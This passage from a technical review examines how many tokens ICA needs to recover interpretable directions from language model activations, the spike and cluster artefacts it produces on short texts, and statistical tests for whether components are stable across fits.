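Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals*, obtained a similar result with a different measure. They project the data onto each direction and compare the whole resulting distribution with a Gaussian, using the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far the data would have to move to match the Gaussian). If n is a large enough multiple of d, the directions that are least Gaussian by this measure lie mostly within the true non-Gaussian subspace. Their theorem applies only when there are few non-Gaussian dimensions, and it recovers the subspace, not the individual sources in it. They also have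 no efficient algorithm for finding these directions.

### The quadratic barrier

Auddy and Yuan showed that maximising the sample kurtosis needs many more samples than this, whatever the algorithm. If d is large and n is below some constant times d², the direction with the highest sample kurtosis is almost perpendicular to every true source. This is probably because, by the single-token calculation, pointing at one token already gives an excess kurtosis of 4 at n = d²/4, which is more than a moderately non-Gaussian source has.

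The theorem is about very large d. Its bound on the overlap with the nearest true source is a constant times √(d^(−1/4) log d). For d = 768, the square root is about 1.1. An overlap can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out unless the unstated constant is small. The theorem also doesn't cover features with very high kurtosis, which can stand out from single tokens at much smaller n.

Robust estimates avoid this problem, but fast algorithms still appear to need about d² samples. Auddy and Yuan proved that no low-degree polynomial algorithm can reliably estimate the directions when n is below d², up to a logarithmic factor. The output of such an algorithm is a low-degree polynomial in the data. This class is large and serves as a model of what fast algorithms can do, but the result does not rule out a fast algorithm of another kind.

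Auddy and Yuan also designed an efficient method that reaches this limit. It uses robust moment estimates to choose a starting direction that overlaps with a source, then runs the usual FastICA updates from there. It needs about d² or d/ε² samples, whichever is larger. For d = 768 and an error ε of 0.1 (about 6 degrees), d² is 589,824 and d/ε² is only 76,800. Most of the samples are therefore needed to find a good starting direction, and refining it takes far fewer.

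### FastICA from a random start

Ricci and colleagues analysed FastICA's usual random start in a model with a single non-Gaussian direction v. Each sample is

x = S(√β ν v + z),

where z is Gaussian noise, ν is +1 or −1 with equal probability, β sets the strength of the signal and S whitens the result, which leaves only v's non-Gaussian shape to distinguish it.

Ricci and colleagues tracked the overlap α between FastICA's current direction w and the true direction v. The overlap is 1 for a perfect match and about 1/√d for a random direction in d dimensions. When d is large, α can stay near its starting value for a long time, which they call the search phase. Once α is clearly above that value, FastICA converges quickly.

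Their main experiment used d = 50 and β = 15, with a starting overlap of 0.14. They drew n new samples for each update, ran four updates, and averaged the results over 15 runs.

| Samples per update | For d = 50 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| d² | 2,500 | Overlap stayed at the level of a random direction |
| d^3.2 | about 273,000 | Overlap rose slowly, with large fluctuations |
| d⁴ | 6,250,000 | Recovery within a few updates |

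Using the same samples for every update gave the same picture.

A rough estimate explains the fourth power. In one update, the part that points toward v is proportional to α³, which is about d^(−3/2) for a random start. The rest is sampling error, an average of n vectors each of length about √d, so its length is about √(d/n). The two parts are equal when n is about d⁴.

Ricci and colleagues proved this for a single update, under mild conditions on the contrast and the source. With d⁴ samples, one update recovers v almost perfectly when d is large. Between d³ and d⁴ samples, the update can improve the overlap, but the overlap still shrinks toward zero as d grows. Between d² and d³ samples, the update does no better than a random guess. The experiment suggests that a few more updates, which the proof does not cover, do not help with d² samples.

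Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the direction after every sample, needs only about d³ samples on the same problem, up to logarithmic factors. Ricci and colleagues reduced this to about d² by averaging the contrast over directions some distance from the current one. This works only if the contrast suits the data. In their model, the method needs about d² samples with kurtosis but more with the standard contrasts.

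In tokens, these scaling laws give the following figures.

| Method | Scaling | d = 768 | d = 2,304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | d | 768 | 2,304 |
| Best known efficient methods | d² | 590,000 | 5.3 million |
| Stochastic gradient descent | d³ | 453 million | 12 billion |
| FastICA from a random start | d⁴ | 348 billion | 28 trillion |

The laws describe how the requirement grows with d but leave out the constants, which could change any figure by a factor of 100 or more. They also assume independent samples, whereas tokens from the same document resemble each other. The figures therefore shouldn't be used as sample sizes. For example, the first row does not mean that 768 tokens are enough for GPT-2 Small.

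### Why real data can need fewer tokens

If the last row applied directly to language models, Liu and Han's million tokens would be far too few, and their clearly interpretable components would be hard to explain. Ricci and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they ran FastICA on random patches of ImageNet photographs and evaluated the contrast on separate patches. The contrast stayed close to its starting value with n = 2d, but with n = 2d² it improved from the first steps, which their theory had not predicted.

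The improvement also appeared on separate patches, so FastICA must have found real non-Gaussian structure, but the experiment doesn't show that it found any true source of the images. The same multiple of d² would be about 1.2 million tokens for GPT-2 Small (d = 768) and 10.6 million for Gemma 2 2B (d = 2,304). Liu and Han's sample is about 1.7d² for GPT-2 Small. For Gemma 2 2B it is about 0.2d², or 0.75m² at layers where they searched m = 1,152 dimensions.

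Ricci and colleagues considered skewness as one explanation, because images have skewed projections and skewness should be easier to detect than kurtosis. But FastICA's standard contrasts are symmetric, so it cannot use skewness. They confirmed this with an artificial source that had skewness but zero excess kurtosis, which FastICA failed to find. They also considered heavy tails, which alone did not remove the need for d⁴ samples in their model. Heavy tails did cause larger fluctuations, which may sometimes help at smaller n.

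Their preferred explanation is that images are strongly non-Gaussian. To measure this, they divided the fourth moment of the data along an edge filter by the fourth moment along a random direction. The ratio is 2 for a source with a Laplace distribution, and it was higher for images. If random directions in GPT-2 Small are close to Gaussian, the ratios for Liu and Han's four example components from that model are roughly 9 to 100. Those examples are not typical, but language models clearly have some directions that are much less Gaussian than a Laplace source. The source in Ricci and colleagues' main experiment, by contrast, had an excess kurtosis of about −1.8, close to the minimum of −2.

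The part of a FastICA update that points toward the source is also proportional to the source's kurtosis κ, at least when FastICA uses kurtosis as its contrast. This lowers the rough estimate of the tokens needed for one update from d⁴ to about d⁴/κ². For d = 768 and κ = 95, that is about 39 million tokens instead of 348 billion.

Having many sources helps even more, because FastICA can then converge on whichever is closest to its starting direction. With d independent sources of equal kurtosis, the informative part of the update has a length of about κ/d, which exceeds the sampling error once n is above about d³/κ². For κ = 95, that is about 50,000 tokens. This is a rough estimate for an ideal case, and Ricci and colleagues leave models with several non-Gaussian directions to future work. Having many sources would not help with heavily superposed features, whose kurtosis is below 1. Still,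 the estimate suggests how a million tokens could be enough for the clearest features in a layer and far too few for the rest.

Searching fewer dimensions also reduces the number of samples needed. To obtain clean edge filters for the measurement above, Ricci and colleagues first used PCA to reduce the patches to 50 dimensions. They then needed only two to five patches per original dimension, about as many as in the fit that found nothing without PCA. The number of samples needed therefore depends on the reduced dimension m rather than the original dimension d. This works well for photographs because the leading principal components contain much of the visible structure. It is less certain that the leading components contain as much of the structure in language models.

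Researchers who apply ICA to electroencephalography (EEG) have a rule of thumb that also depends on the square of the dimension. The number of samples should be some multiple of the number of channels squared, often 20 or more, on the reasoning that the number of weights ICA has to estimate is about the number of channels squared. A multiple of 20 would mean 12 million tokens for d = 768 and 106 million for d = 2,304. But EEG recordings have only tens or hundreds of channels, and their neighbouring samples are strongly correlated, so the multiple may not carry over to activations.

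### Convergence at different sample sizes

Ideally, the fit itself would show whether there were enough tokens. Liu and Han fitted all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small at five sample sizes and counted how many layers met the strict rule (all components converge) and the weaker one (95% converge).

| Tokens | m²/n for m = 768 | Raw activations, strict rule | Rescaled, strict rule | Rescaled, weaker rule |
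|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 590 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 197 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 5.9 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Convergence is no evidence that ICA has recovered real features. By the strict rule, ICA on rescaled activations converged at more layers with 1,000 tokens than with a million, and the smaller fits took about 30% fewer iterations in total. But 1,000 tokens is only 1.3 per dimension, and a direction pointing at any one of them has an excess kurtosis of nearly 600, about twice that of the component for "after".

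Spike artefacts may explain why the smallest fits converge so easily. With so few tokens, each token produces a sharp peak in the contrast. The whitened activations are also nearly perpendicular, so FastICA can settle on hundreds of them at once. From 3,000 tokens upward, the number of converged layers rises steadily from five to eight, which could mean that real features are becoming easier to distinguish. Liu and Han used these fits to compare their convergence rules, and did not report whether the components from the smaller samples matched those from the million-token fit.

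## What happens when it is fitted to one short text?

If a text has at most d + 1 tokens (769 for GPT-2 Small and 8,193 for Llama 3 70B), the scores that ICA can give those tokens do not depend on the activations. A short proof shows this, but there is little direct evidence because no published study seems to have fitted ICA to a single window of language model tokens and checked the components. Liu and Han came closest by fitting ICA to 1,000 tokens, but they took these from positions scattered across many documents and used the fits only to compare convergence rules.

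### Whitening gives every short text the same shape

Take n tokens whose activations are in general position, meaning that they span n − 1 dimensions once we subtract their mean. This is the most that n points can span, and it requires n − 1 ≤ d. Whitening keeps these n − 1 dimensions and gives each of them variance one. If the rows of a matrix Z are the whitened activations, then

ZᵀZ = nI,

and every column of Z sums to zero. Divided by √n, the columns are n − 1 perpendicular unit vectors, all perpendicular to the vector of n ones. Adding that vector, scaled to length one, completes a basis of n-dimensional space. It follows that

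ZZᵀ = nI − J,

where J is the n × n matrix of ones. The entries of ZZᵀ are the inner products between tokens, so every token has squared length n − 1, every pair has inner product −1, and every pair is √(2n) apart. The tokens are the corners of a regular simplex, the equivalent of an equilateral triangle in more dimensions. A page of a novel, a page of computer code and a page of random numbers all give this same shape, up to a rotation. Rescaling the activations to length one beforehand makes no difference.

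A direction w of length one gives the scores y = Zw, which have mean zero and variance one. The converse also holds. For any list y of n numbers with mean zero and variance one, the direction w = Zᵀy/n has length one, and

Zw = (nI − J)y/n = y.

One can therefore pick any five tokens from a 512-token text, whether or not they have anything in common, and find a direction that gives those five one score and the other 507 another. The kurtosis of these scores depends only on how many tokens one picks.

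| Tokens picked out of 512 | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 507 |
| 5 | 97 |
| 20 | 21 |
| 256 | −2 |

FastICA's contrast is an average over the scores, so it has the same peaks for every text of n tokens. If the starting vectors are random, the probability of ending at a given list of scores is also the same for every such text.

### One token against the rest

The most kurtotic list has a score of √(n − 1) at one token and −1/√(n − 1) at all the others. Its excess kurtosis is

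n − 5 + 1/(n − 1),

which is about 507 for 512 tokens. A window of 303 tokens is enough for a spike artefact to exceed 298, the highest value in Liu and Han's audit, and every token in the window provides one.

FastICA tends to converge on a single token even if it starts near a meaningful group. Suppose five tokens share a high score. Raising one score and lowering another, while keeping the sum of their squares fixed, increases the sum of fourth powers. The simplex geometry doesn't prevent this, so the group breaks up until one token remains. The log-cosh contrast also favors single tokens here, although it is much less vulnerable to spikes in large samples.

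The components must be perpendicular to each other, but each can still point almost directly at a different token. For 512 tokens, there are 511 perpendicular directions, each within about 2.4 degrees of a different token. All of them have an excess kurtosis of about 505.

The direction that each of these components adds to an activation is its own token's activation minus the mean of the window, divided by √(n − 1), so ICA has returned the data, centred and rescaled, as its dictionary. The components can still look convincing. If the token is "after", its activation presumably contains whatever direction the model uses for that word, so the component may well respond to "after" in other texts. It will also respond to everything else that was peculiar to that activation.

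Comparing ICA directions with random ones does not reveal the problem. Whitened tokens in a short window have equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so most projections of them look Gaussian, as Meckes explains. ICA directions would therefore stand out from random ones even if the activations were replaced with random numbers.

Fitting on a window also hides real features that have the same strength throughout the text, because subtracting the mean removes them. If the whole window is in Turkish, no component can represent the language, although Liu and Han found a component for Turkish in Gemma 2 2B by fitting on many documents.

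Texts slightly longer than the limit are also affected. With 1,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, a component that points at one typical token gets 77% of its variance from that token, compared with 99.8% for 512 tokens. At 10,000 tokens the share is still almost 8%. Up to 769 tokens, adding text makes the worst artefact more extreme, because its kurtosis rises by about one per extra token.

### Non-Gaussian projections of pure noise

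Projection pursuit, the search for directions along which data look interesting, is a closely related problem in statistics. *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) examines what this search can find in pure Gaussian noise. According to a summary by Mukherjee and colleagues, the answer depends on the ratio of dimensions to samples, d/n. If d/n goes to zero, the data look Gaussian in every direction. If d/n goes to infinity, then for any given distribution there is very likely a direction along which the noise follows it.

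*Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) restates this theorem and concludes from it that if cell types differ in gene expression, some projection will show the clusters. That is true, but when d is much larger than n, some projection of pure noise will show clusters too, so finding one is not evidence that the cell types are real.

The simplex proof is an exact counterpart for whitened data. It does not rely on a limit or on the data being Gaussian, and it covers every distribution of n scores with mean zero and variance one.

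Bickel and colleagues and Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, showed that when n is comparable to d, noise still has non-Gaussian projections, but they can't be arbitrarily far from Gaussian. These results concern which directions exist, and practical algorithms may not be able to find them.

Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, determined which projections of noise can be found by algorithms whose output changes smoothly with the data, including many gradient-based methods. The output of FastICA with a few tanh updates probably also changes smoothly, except when n is close to d, because whitening then divides by variances near zero.

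Their answer is simplest for the absolute values of the scores. Each token's score can be pictured as the end point of a random walk. If the step size σ is always 1, the end points follow a standard normal distribution. The algorithm can change the step sizes, but the average of (σ − 1)² over the walks must never exceed d/n. It can reach exactly the distributions that such walks produce, along with the limits of those distributions.

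The scores can move from their Gaussian values by a root mean square of at most √(d/n), which shrinks as the number of tokens, n, grows. For d = 768, the limit is 0.32 with 7,680 tokens and 0.03 with a million. An algorithm can spread this movement over many tokens or concentrate it on a few. Concentrating it all on one token would move that token's score by √d, which is the single-token spike described earlier.

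Huang and colleagues regard a projection as a sign of real structure only if algorithms cannot find one like it in noise. This is a sensible standard for ICA too, although their theorem assumes Gaussian data and holds in the limit of large n and d. For a whitened window with n ≤ d + 1, no list of scores could meet this standard.

### Spurious clusters

Searching for high kurtosis can produce spikes as artefacts, and searching for low kurtosis produces artefacts too. Grozavescu and Girolami applied their search for the lowest kurtosis to data in which a few dimensions contain a signal and the rest are independent Gaussian noise. If the number of samples, n, is even and there are at least n − 1 noise dimensions, some direction made entirely of noise reaches the minimum excess kurtosis of −2 in the sample, even though its true excess kurtosis is zero and it is perpendicular to the signal.

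On the simplex, a direction can give half the tokens a score of +1 and the other half −1. These scores have mean zero, variance one and an excess kurtosis of −2, and they look like two perfectly separated clusters. For 512 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵² ways to choose the halves. FastICA can settle on any of them, because its update leaves such scores unchanged apart from sign and scale, and corrects small departures from them.

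Grozavescu and Girolami also proved that noise produces misleading minima even with too few dimensions for the kurtosis to reach −2, and that these minima deepen as the number of dimensions searched increases. Testing the direction on tokens held out from the fit would reveal the failure, since the kurtosis on those tokens would be near zero, but it would not provide a better direction.

### Spikes and bumps

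ICA users encountered these artefacts long before anyone fitted ICA to a language model. In *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, Särelä and Vigário (2003) demonstrated two kinds in artificial signals and in magnetoencephalograms, which are recordings of the brain's magnetic field. With too few samples or a lot of noise, ICA returns spikes. If the signals have a 1/f power spectrum, in which slow fluctuations carry most of the power, it returns bumps, which rise and fall over many neighbouring samples. They argue that bumps are the more severe problem and that the strict ICA model offers no solution to them. This is plausible because that model ignores the order of the samples, so it cannot represent slow variation.

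Bumps matter for text because neighbouring tokens usually share a topic, a speaker and a sentence. In the simplex, ICA can always find sharp spikes, however smoothly the activations vary. It finds bumps instead when the data are first reduced to a few slowly varying dimensions.

Suppose a text of 512 tokens consists of 32 passages of 16 tokens each, and we keep 31 dimensions in which the activations are constant within each passage. The data then contain only 32 distinct points, which whitening turns into the vertices of a simplex. The component with the highest kurtosis separates one passage from the other 31, and its excess kurtosis is 32 − 5 + 1/31, or about 27. For independent noise, the usual estimate is m²/n, which is about 1.9 with m = 31 dimensions and n = 512 tokens.

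Such a component would look like a topic. It would be high throughout one passage and nearly flat elsewhere, and an annotator could easily describe what the passage is about. Liu and Han's financial component has a similar trace in the sentence about the bank, but that sentence was not used to fit the component. The same trace would be weak evidence if the component had been fitted to the window itself.

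### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would give an average the same precision as the n correlated samples one has. If the correlation between scores k tokens apart is ρₖ, then for an average of the scores it is roughly

n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)).

If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring tokens and is multiplied by 0.9 for each further token of separation, the denominator is 19, so 512 tokens are equivalent to 512/19, or about 27, independent ones.

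A text's effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated and on the direction. For Gaussian scores with the same correlations, it is about 54 for estimating a variance, because squared scores lose their correlation faster than the scores themselves. A component for the word "after" has little correlation from one token to the next, so its effective sample size is close to the number of tokens. A component for a topic may have only as many independent samples as the text has changes of topic.

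Grammar and vocabulary repeat within a text, but many other features occur only once. If a text quotes one person's letter, a direction that separates the letter from the rest of the text could represent quotation, the letter's author, its date or its subject. More tokens from the same letter would not show which of these it represents.

### Searching fewer dimensions

The simplest remedy is to reduce the data with PCA before running ICA. For 512 independent tokens, the noise level m²/n is 0.8 if we keep m = 20 dimensions and about 20 if we keep 100. A feature that is active on five of these tokens has an excess kurtosis of 97, so it would stand out clearly at m = 20, as long as PCA keeps its direction.

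Reducing the activations with PCA before running ICA may well remove a rare feature, because PCA keeps the directions with the most variance. A feature that is on at five of 512 tokens has about 1/26 of the variance of an equally strong feature that is on at half of them. PCA therefore tends to discard the rare features that ICA is best at finding and to keep common ones.

The noise level of 0.8 is also too low if the remaining dimensions vary slowly. In the example with 32 passages, a component that picks out one passage would have an excess kurtosis of about 10 at m = 20, so reducing the dimensions would have replaced spikes with bumps.

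Outliers are another difficulty. Liu and Han cite earlier work on massive activations and on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention. The first token of a text often has massive activations and is also an attention sink. If its activation vector has a much larger norm than the others, it can take up a leading principal component by itself, and the single-token spike then survives any dimensionality reduction. Rescaling the activations limits this effect, and leaving out the first token is an easy precaution.

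### Restricting the search to a known subspace

Choosing the subspace in advance avoids having to estimate it from the window. In Grozavescu and Girolami's model, a known matrix determines which dimensions can contain the signal, so they search only those. In principle this loses nothing, because mixing a direction from the signal subspace with independent Gaussian noise can only bring its excess kurtosis closer to zero. The mixing multiplies the excess kurtosis by λ², where λ is the share of variance that comes from the signal. Their experiments looked for negative kurtosis, but the same formula shows that the direction in which a rare feature has its highest kurtosis also lies inside the subspace.

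They compared this search with finding the subspace by PCA, and measured how strong the signal had to be for each to succeed.

| Dimensions | Samples | Strength needed to find the subspace by PCA | Strength needed to search the known subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 2.20 | 0.92 |
| 128 | 4,096 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| 32 | 262,144 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

When samples were scarce relative to the dimensions, as they are in a short window, finding the subspace was the harder task, so knowing it in advance helped most. But the point where the two tasks became equally hard moved by two orders of magnitude when a different direction had the largest variance.

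A language model has no single matrix that separates signal from noise in this way. One substitute is the subspace spanned by a few components from a corpus fit. Another is the part of the activation that an attention head reads, which has 64 dimensions in GPT-2 Small and gives a noise level of 8 for 512 independent tokens. The subspace must be chosen without looking at the window, or the choice itself can fit the noise. Grozavescu and Girolami used artificial data with two components, so it is unclear how well any of this would work on activations.

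### Using the order of the tokens

Some methods of source separation need no kurtosis at all. AMUSE starts from whitened data and computes the covariance between each sample and the one τ steps earlier. If the sources are uncorrelated with each other at that lag, this matrix is

R(τ) = U diag(ρ₁(τ), ρ₂(τ), …) Uᵀ,

where U is the unknown rotation and ρᵢ(τ) is the autocorrelation of source i. The eigenvectors of R(τ) are then the source directions, as long as no two sources have the same autocorrelation. SOBI extends this to several lags by looking for one rotation that makes all the matrices as close to diagonal as possible.

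These methods suit features that persist for different lengths of time, such as a topic and a quotation. They would be much less useful for features tied to single words, because nearly all of these features have autocorrelations close to zero. With 512 tokens, each entry of R(τ) has a sampling error of at least about 0.04, so these methods can't separate features whose autocorrelations differ by less than that.

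AMUSE also fails completely in a window of at most d + 1 tokens. Any list of scores can be obtained, so the most strongly autocorrelated lists are the same for every text. At a lag of one token, they are approximately sine waves over the token positions, starting with the slowest. AMUSE therefore also requires reducing the dimensions first.

The closest work on language models is by Song, Sun and colleagues, in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*. In their model, each feature depends on features at earlier tokens, on other features at the same token, and on fresh noise:

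zₜ = Σ B_τ zₜ₋τ + M zₜ + εₜ.

Song and colleagues proved that autocovariances, together with non-Gaussian noise, determine the features up to order and scale if the matrix M is sparse in a particular way. Their assumptions are more realistic for text than those of AMUSE, which requires different features to be uncorrelated across tokens. But the theorem assumes that there are no more features than dimensions, which excludes superposition, and that the autocovariances are known exactly, which isn't possible with a window of a few hundred tokens. They estimate their model with an extension of the sparse autoencoder, so it is not a method for single short texts.

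### A different factorisation

One could also use a different method from ICA for short texts. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) split a table of activations into a chosen number of features and a table of non-negative coefficients, which records how strongly each feature contributes to each token (*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*). They applied this to the neurons in a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), not to the residual stream.

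With 100 features, more than three quarters of them responded more strongly to new sentences about their described concept than to neutral sentences. The features also did better on this test than those from sparse autoencoders of the same size trained on the same data, though Shafran and colleagues think more tuning might improve the autoencoders.

This method may work better with small samples because it doesn't whiten the data, so it doesn't magnify directions with almost no variance. However, it has a similar single-token problem: with as many features as tokens, it could reproduce the data perfectly by using each token's activation as a feature. To avoid this, the number of features would have to be far below n. Shafran and colleagues did not set out to test single windows.

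### Pooling texts, or fitting on a corpus

The most direct remedy is more text. A hundred windows of 512 tokens give 51,200 tokens, which lowers the noise level for 768 dimensions to 11.5. Liu and Han suggest that because refitting ICA takes little compute, it may help find directions specific to one task or kind of text. Fitting it to a collection of contracts, for example, could reveal distinctions that a general corpus would blur. But bumps can also span whole documents. A component that separates one text from the other 99 can have an excess kurtosis of up to 95, so the number of texts matters as well as the number of tokens.

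Fitting ICA on a large corpus and then applying the components to the short text avoids this problem, because a high score at one token cannot come from fitting that token. Features that stay active throughout the text also remain visible, because centering subtracts the corpus mean rather than the text's own mean.

We still have to allow for the number of scores. A 512-token text produces 393,216 scores per layer in GPT-2 Small, and if they were all Gaussian, we would expect about one to exceed 4.7 in absolute value. Liu and Han's components for "after" and gaming language scored far higher than that in their test prompts, so chance is not a plausible explanation for those scores. A weaker score is best compared with the same component's scores across the corpus, since many components have heavy tails.

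The main drawback of fitting to a corpus is that the fit can miss features specific to the text, such as a character who appears only in one story. Taking the whitening from the corpus and fitting only the rotation on the text does not reliably recover them, because the fit can still pick directions that spike on a single token. In pure noise with 768 dimensions and 512 tokens, a direction that points at one token still has an excess kurtosis of about 180.

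## How can one tell a stable component from an accident of the sample?

One can test a component by fitting ICA again and checking whether it reappears. What this shows depends on what changed between the two fits. Himberg and Hyvärinen (2003), in *ICASSO*, distinguish the statistical errors caused by a finite sample from a second problem, which is that real data never exactly follow the ICA model, so the contrast function can have many equally good local optima. The choice of m, the number of dimensions searched, is a third source of variation.

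| What changes between fits | What stays the same | What a missing component suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting vectors | Tokens and m | The search has several possible end points |
| Tokens, taken from other documents | m | The component depended on particular tokens, or on the start |
| m | Tokens | The component depended on which dimensions the fit kept |

New tokens also change the path of the search, so one should first measure how much the starting vectors alone matter. Starting the second fit from the directions the first one found also helps. If a direction barely moves, the new tokens support it, even if a random start might have missed it.

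### Repeated runs and the stability index

ICASSO is the standard test for the effect of the random start. stabilized-ica's *Icasso algorithm*, the documentation of a current implementation, describes the main steps:

1. Run ICA several times with different starting vectors and, optionally, a different bootstrap sample each time.
2. Compute the absolute correlation between every pair of components from all the runs.
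3. Group the components into m clusters by average linkage, which repeatedly merges the two groups with the highest average similarity.

Ten runs with 768 components each give 7,680 components and about 29 million pairs. Each cluster of similar components then gets a stability index, the average similarity within the cluster minus the average similarity between its members and all other components. If all ten runs return the same component, the index is about 0.97 rather than 1, because unrelated directions in 768 dimensions still have an average absolute correlation of about 0.03.

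Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito (2004) tried this on recordings of brain activity. According to the research registry SciCrunch, the components they expected were reliable, but so were some they could not easily interpret. We therefore can't tell what a component means from a high index.

If every run used the same tokens, a high index also doesn't show that the component would appear in other data. Suppose ten runs on a 512-token window all converge to components that each point at a single token. Two components that point at the same token are within about 5 degrees of each other, so most clusters would have an index above 0.9 even though every component is a spike artefact.

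In a milder example from brain imaging, *Functional Network Overlap as Revealed by fMRI Using sICA* reports that most components in each of four datasets had an index above 0.8. But of the 42 components the researchers matched across the datasets, 13 had at least one correlation below 0.5 among their matches. The datasets came from different experiments, so some of these differences may be real.

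### Bootstrap

The bootstrap imitates a new sample by drawing n tokens from the old one with replacement. Meinecke and colleagues (2002) adapted it to ICA, as *Independent component analysis and beyond* (Harmeling, 2004) explains. They first unmix the data with the original fit, so a perfect refit would change only the order, signs and scale of the components. They then resample, refit and measure how far each component has turned. A large average angle means the component is unreliable.

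Ordinary bootstrap assumes independent samples, so with text it is better to resample whole documents. A more serious weakness is that bootstrap can make a spike artefact look stable. Each resample contains about 63% of the original tokens, some more than once, so the token behind the artefact appears in most resamples, and duplicates make the spike sharper. Resampling documents has the same problem with a component that responds to only one document.

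Repeated fits can also show that a group of components is stable even when its members aren't. In the earlier example of a model that represents the time of day on a circle, each refit would choose new axes within the same plane. Harmeling detects this with a grouping matrix. If Uᵢⱼ is the weight of original component j in new component i, with each row of U scaled to length one, the entry for components j and k is the average over refits of

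Σᵢ |Uᵢⱼ| |Uᵢₖ|.

Two components that rotate freely within their own plane have an entry of about 0.64 with each other and entries near zero with all other components. Several hundred noise components that mix freely would also have entries of about 0.64 with one another, but they would form one large block. A small block is therefore a sign of a stable plane or subspace.

### Noise injection

Harmeling's own method perturbs the data instead of resampling them. Let Y be the component scores, scaled to variance one, and let N be Gaussian noise of the same size. He computes

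Ỹ = cos(χ) Y + sin(χ) N,

mixes the result with a random matrix, runs ICA again and measures how far each component has turned. He repeats this with fresh noise and takes the root mean square of the angles. The method treats the ICA algorithm as a black box, so it needs no changes for different algorithms.

He set χ to π/8, or 22.5 degrees, which makes noise about 15% of the variance and reduces kurtosis to 73% of its original value. With this setting, the estimated angles roughly matched the true errors in experiments with mixtures of two sounds, where he could measure the errors on fresh data. The right setting for language model activations might be different.

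Noise injection should be better than bootstrap at detecting spike artefacts. In a large sample, the noise turns a typical token's whitened activation by about 22.5 degrees in a random direction. A component that points at this token turns with it, whereas a component supported by thousands of tokens hardly moves, because their noise averages out. However, a whitened activation three times as long as is typical turns by only about 8 degrees, so a component that points at such an outlier could still appear stable. So could a component that responds to a single long document, because many tokens support it.

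### Matching components from two halves

The most direct way to test whether a component depends on the sample is to split the documents into two halves, fit ICA to each half and compare the components. Splitting the tokens at random isn't enough, because a component specific to one document could then appear in both halves. Liu and Han's sample has roughly 100 tokens per document, so each half would contain about 50 tokens from nearly every document.

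Components have no fixed order or sign, so one compares those from the two halves by absolute cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Without the one-to-one rule, a single component in one half could be the best match for several in the other.

Even unrelated components have a best match. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, and the largest of m such values is about

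√(2 ln m / d).

The chance level is 0.13 for m = d = 768. It is much higher in a small space, which matters for short texts because they require a small m.

| Dimensions searched (m = d) | Best match expected by chance | Cosine needed for significance at 5%, two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 768 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 2,304 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

(The formula overstates the chance level somewhat in small spaces. For m = 20, the median best match is about 0.46.)

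These figures assume that every direction is equally likely, which is roughly true only in whitened coordinates. Raw activations vary mostly along a few directions. If unrelated components effectively occupied only 50 dimensions, their best matches would have cosines of about 0.5. One can avoid this by whitening both halves with the same matrix, or by correlating the two fits' component scores on a third set of tokens.

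### A significance test across datasets

The last column of the table comes from a test that Hyvärinen developed for brain recordings. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, in *Testing in unsupervised learning (ICA, really), with applications to brain imaging*, present a version for directions. It assumes that one whitening matrix fits every dataset. The null hypothesis is that ICA then returned a completely random rotation for each dataset, either because the algorithm failed or because the datasets have nothing in common. Under this hypothesis, if γ is the cosine between two directions in the whitened space,

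t = γ√(d − 1) / √(1 − γ²)

follows a Student's t distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom.

*Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) extended the test to component scores, such as maps of brain activity. Similarities between maps depend on how smooth they are, so the extended test estimates the null distribution from the data instead of deriving it.

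The test has to correct for many comparisons. In the 2013 version, each component's best match in another dataset counts as one test, with a p-value adjusted for its being the best of m candidates. With r datasets there are m·r(r − 1)/2 such tests, and a new cluster requires a p-value below 0.05 divided by this number. Adding components to an existing cluster requires only a p-value below 0.05/(r − 2), since one wrong member does less harm than an entirely false cluster.

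In simulations with 12 artificial subjects and 40 components each, Hyvärinen and Ramkumar planted patterns that some of the subjects shared. They aimed for at most a 10% chance of any false cluster. The actual rate reached about 10% in many cases, and 15% when the noise had heavy tails. Language model activations have heavy tails too, so the error rate may also exceed the target for them.

They also applied the test to brain scans from ten people at rest and varied the number of dimensions kept.

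| Dimensions kept (m) | Clusters found | Components that joined a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 30% |
| 48 | 36 | 31% |
| 75 | 93 | 49% |

At every setting, more than half of the components had no significant counterpart in another person, and the choice of m changed the result considerably. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar cite earlier work in which a well-known brain network appeared as one component in a ten-dimensional fit and as four in a 50-dimensional fit. Under strict one-to-one matching, such a split would count as a failure. Comparisons between fits with different m should also allow for the part of a direction that lies outside the smaller space. If that part accounts for 30% of the direction's squared length, the highest possible cosine is √0.7, or about 0.84.

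In a wide layer, even a small cosine similarity between two components can be statistically significant. With 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.19 is significant, but it corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, and the two components share less than 4% of their variance. A practical criterion for calling them the same component has to be much stricter than significance.

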